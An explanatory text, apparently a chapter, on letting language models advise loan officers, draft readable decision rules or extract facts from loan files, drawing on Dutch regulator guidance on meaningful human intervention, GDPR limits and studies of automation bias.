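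The law doesn't clearly require a lender to prefer a readable model. Rudin has proposed banning opaque models for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, but this is not a general rule in the EU or the United States. A lender can choose an opaque model because it gets two more decisions in 100 right, provided the lender can still explain each refusal. If a regulator later finds those explanations inadequate, the lender may have to replace the model or pay a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

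## Letting generative AI advise while a person or a written rule decides

A lender that can't explain a language model's refusals may still want to use the model, because it can read a 40-page loan file in seconds. The model could advise a loan officer, who decides and gives her own reasons. It could also help write a rule that makes the decision, or find the facts that the rule needs. The model would still be opaque, but the reasons given to the applicant would come from the officer or the rule. The first approach works only if the officer does more than copy the model's advice, and the second only if the rule is applied to correct facts.

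### Advice about the facts and advice about the answer

Suppose the model's note to the loan officer reads, "Debts: 45% of income (page 3). Late payments: one, in March (page 17)." The officer still has to decide what these facts mean for the loan, and she needs a reason of her own to do that. If the note instead reads, "High risk, 8 out of 10. Refuse," she can just click "agree". If the applicant later asks why the loan was refused, she will have to think of a reason that fits the model's answer, much as a language model does when asked to explain an answer it has already given.

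A recommendation is also hard to ignore once somebody has seen it. People tend to hold on to the first information they get, an effect called anchoring. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, discusses this effect. In one of its examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant's cover letter a 9 for leadership. The interviewer can't justify an impression as neatly as a number, so she starts to doubt herself. A loan officer who had phoned our applicant and believed her account of the late payment would be in the same position when she saw "8 out of 10".

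The draft also considers when the person gets involved. If she only checks a finished output, the decision has in effect already been made, especially if nobody knows how the algorithm produced that output. The authority accepts that a thorough review at that stage can still be meaningful. But a person can contribute more easily when the software supplies information about one part of the case and she has to put the parts together. The draft suggests, for example, that software could name particular risks, such as theft or vandalism, instead of giving one general risk score.

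Advice about the facts can also steer a decision. A one-page summary leaves out most of a 40-page file. If it mentions the late payment but not the hospital letter that explains it, the officer will form her own reasons from incomplete evidence. She can then tell the applicant truthfully what she considered, even though the model's omission changed the outcome. Page references let her check only what the summary includes. To find omissions, the lender would need people to read a sample of whole files and look for important facts that the summaries missed.

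### What makes a person's part in the decision meaningful

In EU law, the prohibition on automated decisions doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved, so a lender has good reason to want its loan officers' involvement to count as such. The Dutch authority published its final guidance on this on 23 July 2025 and used it two weeks later in a letter to the Dutch tax office. The letter's annex, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), says that involvement is meaningful when a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences, and sets out what that requires.

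The first requirement is information beyond the software's output. An employee may not be making a meaningful assessment if she can't see all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned could add, or can't take individual circumstances into account. In the consultation draft's examples, an algorithm flags an amount as possible fraud because of a misplaced comma, or draws the wrong conclusion from a blank address field when the person's address is protected. An employee would often see what had happened, but she would need to be able to look at the form.

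She must also be competent, meaning she could make the decision herself and understands in outline how the software gets its results. According to the draft, training should cover the most important inputs, how the output changes when they change, and how often the algorithm is wrong. A lender can teach its staff all of this about a small decision tree in a few minutes. With a language model, the lender could report an error rate, but it would need many experiments to find out which facts usually matter most, and the answer might not hold for the next file.

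The draft adds that someone with no insight into an algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment to judge its output. This is a serious problem for recommendations from opaque models, because the officer must either redo the assessment, in which case the recommendation has saved her little work, or have no basis for agreeing with it.

Authority means that the person can overrule the software and does so when necessary. In Polish employment offices, formal authority had little effect. From 2014 to 2019, the offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers were allowed to change the result. According to the Dutch draft, a handbook informed advisers that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely overruled the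 algorithm. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also blames heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines.

Finally, the person needs time. The authority sets no minimum, because a minor decision needs less time than a serious one. But an officer who has to process 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which isn't enough to read 40 pages. According to the annex, if time pressure or an unclear system hinders an employee, the decision may count as solely automated after all. The lender would then need one of the exceptions in the GDPR.

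An organisation may not know whether it meets these requirements. The Dutch tax office told the authority that it used more than 100 tools to pick out tax returns and other cases that needed extra attention. It reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and said it didn't know for a small number. The authority didn't consider the first figure sufficient, and asked the tax office to find out whether the involvement was meaningful.

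The final guidance recommends monitoring, including tracking how often people override the software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software was wrong. Suppose an officer rejects 20 of a model's 1,000 recommendations. If the model made 20 errors, she may have caught them all, but if it made 100, she missed at least 80.

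The draft proposes a better test, which it calls mystery shopping. The lender deliberately gives the officer some wrong recommendations, without letting them affect real applicants, and counts how many she rejects. If she rejects only 15 of 50, and the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the model's real ones, the lender has good evidence that she would miss most of the real ones too.

### Official rules for judges and civil servants

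Some public bodies have limited AI to an advisory role. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires any use of AI by judges or on their behalf to be consistent with their duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance suggests that AI tools may help to summarise large bodies of text and perform administrative tasks, but warns against using them for legal research or analysis. The accompanying announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), stresses that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name.

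This resembles the distinction between advice about the facts and advice about the answer. A judge who reads a summary of 500 pages of evidence still has to work out what the law requires, while one who asks for the legal analysis receives the reasons along with the result. A warning leaves more to the individual judge than a prohibition does. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India went further than a warning and adopted a policy that forbids the district courts under it from using AI tools to reach findings or judgments.

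Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess how much a system could affect people and place it at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. This protects people from being refused by a system without anyone looking, but an official who approves a recommendation after ten seconds has still formally made the final decision. The Dutch requirements are useful because they concern what the official does before approving the recommendation.

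### Do people notice when the advice is wrong?

All these rules rely on people being able to tell good advice from bad. The main reason to doubt that they can is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. People can also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. According to the Dutch draft, this often happens when algorithms make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan.

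Showing an officer the model's reasons may not help the officer reject bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as the people themselves. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

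These participants were not professionals, and the explanations came from systems older than today's language models. Still, the result fits the experiments with New York flats. It is especially worrying with language models because they can write a convincing paragraph for either answer.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received only correct suggestions, while the other half received suggestions into which the researchers had put errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on average, and the second scored about 73%.

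Some of this gap would exist even if the doctors had spotted every wrong suggestion, because they would have had to solve those three cases without help. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. It does show that trained doctors who were free to ignore the software did not make up for its errors.

Making people judge first is the most obvious way to reduce automation bias. The officer reads the file, records "approve" or "refuse" with a reason, and only then sees the model's recommendation. This is an example of cognitive forcing, the term researchers use for designs that make people think before they see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. One asked for a first decision, another made people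 wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with explanations alone. But they liked the designs less, and the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Having an officer judge each file before seeing the model's recommendation also takes longer. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to read a file and decide, but only five to check a recommendation. For 1,000 files, judging first takes about 333 hours and checking takes about 83. A lender that bought the model to save work would lose almost all the saving, though it would gain a second opinion on each file. It could instead ask for a first judgement on one file in ten. That would take about 108 hours in total and show the lender how often the officer and the model disagreed when she hadn't seen its answer, but it would do little for the applicants in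 the other 900 files.

A note that contains only facts and page references avoids part of this dilemma, because it gives the officer no recommendation to follow. She still needs time to check the pages, and she may still trust a wrong fact. But if the note lists two late payments and page 17 shows only one, she can find the error by opening that page, whereas a rating such as "high risk, 8 out of 10" has no page she can check it against.

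### Rules that a language model writes

A lender that doesn't want to depend on its officers' alertness can let a written rule decide. The small tree came from a program that searched past loans, but a language model can also propose rules, drawing on what its training text contains about credit. It writes them as ordinary computer code, which then runs without the model. The lender's rule needs only one line:

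`refuse = debt_ratio > 0.40 and late_payments >= 1`

The line is readable in the same way as the tree, and it always gives the same answer for the same two numbers. If the rule is right, the lender can use it even though nobody can follow how the model came to write it, just as the lender can use a rule an employee suggested without knowing how the employee thought of it.

Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, tried this in venture capital, which is investment in young companies. Their data described the education and careers of 4,500 company founders. About 9% had succeeded, meaning their company was sold, went public or raised more than $500 million. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 the structure of the data and 120 profiles, half of them from successful founders, and asked it for 30 yes-or-no rules in code. One rule checks whether a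 founder attended one of the world's top 50 universities and had already sold a company or taken one public.

Software then ran each rule on all the founders. A rule was supposed to pass if the founders who matched it succeeded significantly more often than average and made up between 1% and 50% of the total. In the first round, 19 of the 30 rules showed a significant effect. The researchers then looked for groups of founders that these rules could not tell apart, described those groups to the model and asked for 30 more rules. 21 of the new rules showed a significant effect. A logistic regression gave each rule a weight, so the final model works much like a scoring system.

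Using code, the researchers needed one request to a language model per round. Asking the model whether each founder met each rule's condition would have taken 135,000 questions for 30 rules and 4,500 founders, and the same question could have received different answers on different days.

They measured precision, the share of the chosen founders who succeeded, and recall, the share of all successful founders whom the method chose. The last column combines the two and gives more weight to precision:

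| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| o3, asked directly | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| Written rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Written rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |

Mahesh and colleagues conclude that their rules outperform GPT-4o. The second version has better precision but a slightly lower combined score. Its figures are also inconsistent. The combined score is 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% give about 30%, not 25%. The researchers averaged their results over five groups of founders, which could explain some of the difference, but one of the numbers may be wrong.

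The results are also probably too favourable, because the software chose the rules using data on all 4,500 founders, including those it later used for testing. The rule with the strongest effect in the second round picks out founders with experience in computer security. It matched 0.38% of the founders, or about 17 people, of whom about ten had succeeded. That is very little evidence, and the share is below the researchers' own minimum of 1%. GPT-4o and o3 are also old models by now. The study is still a reason to think that fixed rules can come close to a language model's direct answers when the data are already in columns, though not that they will do so for loans.

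Statistical tests selected these rules, and nobody had to approve them. A lender would need a person to approve the rules, because a test can't determine whether a rule is acceptable. Founders from the world's top ten universities succeeded 2.18 times as often as the average founder. An investor might be happy to use that fact, but a lender with a similar rule could end up favouring people from wealthy families.

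The person also has to check that the code does what the lender intends. If the policy's cutoff is "above 40%" and the model writes "40% or more", the lender will refuse people who should get a loan. Tests with debts of 39%, 40% and 41%, each with and without a late payment, would reveal the mistake. The lender should also test a file with the number of late payments missing, since the code might treat a blank as zero. Once the rule has passed, nobody has to repeat these tests for each applicant.

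Automation bias can also affect the person who makes a single check. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which researchers secretly gave analysts' AI assistants random preferences about how to set up an analysis, such as which outcome to measure and which group to study. The expert analysts' choices matched these preferences 86% of the time. Several choices may have been reasonable, so following the assistant wasn't necessarily a mistake. But because the preferences were random, the match suggests that the analysts often let the assistant make choices that were theirs to make. A lender could guard against this by writing down what the rule should predict, and why, before asking the model for a draft.

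The organisation should then record the grounds for each condition, because an applicant who can read "debts above 40%" is still entitled to ask why the limit isn't 45%. The Dutch tax office had written rules in many of its tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. For 40% of the tools, the criteria came from general experience, and for almost 15% nobody had recorded their origin. The authority found neither sufficient. It expects each criterion to be based on the law or on validated research, and the organisation to check regularly whether the rule disadvantages a particular group.

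### Facts that a language model finds

A written rule needs its facts in columns, whereas much of a loan file is text. A language model can fill the gap by reading the file and answering a few fixed questions. For our applicant, it might produce this:

| Question | Answer | Quotation from the file | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debts? | £13,500 | "Outstanding balances: £13,500" | 3 |
| Annual income? | £30,000 | "Salary £30,000 per year" | 3 |
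| Late payments in the past year? | One, March | "Instalment due 1 March, received 9 April" | 17 |

Ordinary software divides the debts by the income and gets 45%. The tree then applies its two tests and refuses the loan. The language model contributed only three entries to the decision, and each is a claim about the file that can be true or false.

Software can check that each quotation appears word for word in the file, which exposes any the model invented. A clerk can read the sentences before and after each quotation, in case the late instalment belonged to somebody else. The lender can also send the table to the applicant before deciding, since she knows better than any clerk whether she paid late in March.

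*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way to study large collections of documents. One language model writes multiple-choice questions, and another answers them for each document and can point to the passages that support its answers. A more transparent statistical model then analyses the answers. The method doesn't decide individual cases, so it provides no evidence about how accurate a lender's decisions would be. To save money, the system can also predict the answers for documents that the language model hasn't read, based on similar ones, which would be dangerous in lending. A lender that did this could record a late payment for our applicant because people with similar files had paid late.

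The accuracy of the whole arrangement depends on both the extraction and the rule. The largest DeepSeek model in the study of Finnish patient records got about one answer in 20 wrong. Suppose the lender's model is wrong equally often about whether there is a late payment, and makes no other mistakes. Suppose also that 2,000 new applicants are divided like the 100 past borrowers on whom the lender built its tree:

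| Applicants | Number | Wrong about the late payment | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts above 40%, late payment | 500 | 25 | Approved instead of refused |
| Debts above 40%, no late payment | 300 | 15 | Refused instead of approved |
| Debts of 40% or less | 1,200 | 60 | None |

An error rate of 5% in one fact therefore changes 40 of 2,000 decisions, or 2%. The 15 people whom the lender wrongly refuses have a strong reason to complain and can see from the table what went wrong, but the 25 whom it wrongly approves will probably say nothing. If the lender corrects only the errors that applicants report, it will keep making the others, so its clerks should also check some of the approvals.

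Quotations give much less protection against omissions. If the model's answer is "no late payments", there is no sentence to quote, and somebody would have to search the whole file to be sure. Missing a late payment would help our applicant, but the model could equally miss the bank's letter on page 31, which explains that the March instalment arrived late because of a fault in the bank's own system. The answer would then be misleading even though the quotation from page 17 was accurate.

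The choice of questions matters just as much. The lender's table has no row for a stay in hospital, so the tree treats people who paid late because they were in hospital like everyone else who paid late. People should choose the questions and publish them. If a language model chose the questions for each applicant, it could influence the result by asking one about her late payments and another about his steady job, and nobody would know why the questions differed.

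The questions also have to be narrow. A clerk can use a calendar to check the answer to "Did any instalment arrive more than 30 days after it was due?", but has no similar way to check the answer to "Does the applicant manage money responsibly?" If the lender put the second question to the model and built a tree with the single test "responsible or not", the tree would be readable, but the model would still be making the decision opaquely. Some questions fall between these extremes, such as whether a late payment had a good medical reason. The lender can make that one checkable by asking only whether the file contains a letter from a doctor or hospital for the same month, or it can leave the judgement to a loan officer.

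The EU's law on automated decisions still applies if nobody reviews the tree's refusals. A separate company that sold the extracted facts might also be responsible, since SCHUFA unsuccessfully argued that it only supplied information others relied on. But a person can review the tree's decisions much more easily. The Dutch draft says that organisations can generally arrange meaningful human intervention well for algorithms that follow a simple tree or formula.

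The applicant gains the most from this arrangement. Suppose she recognises the March instalment and sends the bank's letter about the fault. The clerk changes "one" to "none", the tree runs again, and she gets the loan. She doesn't need an expert, and the lender doesn't need to run experiments on its language model. If the model had made the decision, the lender could have added the letter to the file and asked again. But after a second refusal she still wouldn't have known why, and an approval might have come from random token sampling rather than from the letter.

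The applicant may have an objection that the table doesn't cover, such as having paid late because she was in hospital. The tree can't account for this, but a loan officer can, if the officer is allowed to override the tree and must write down the reason. When the same reason comes up often enough, the lender can add a question to the table and a test to the tree, so later applicants won't have to ask for an exception.
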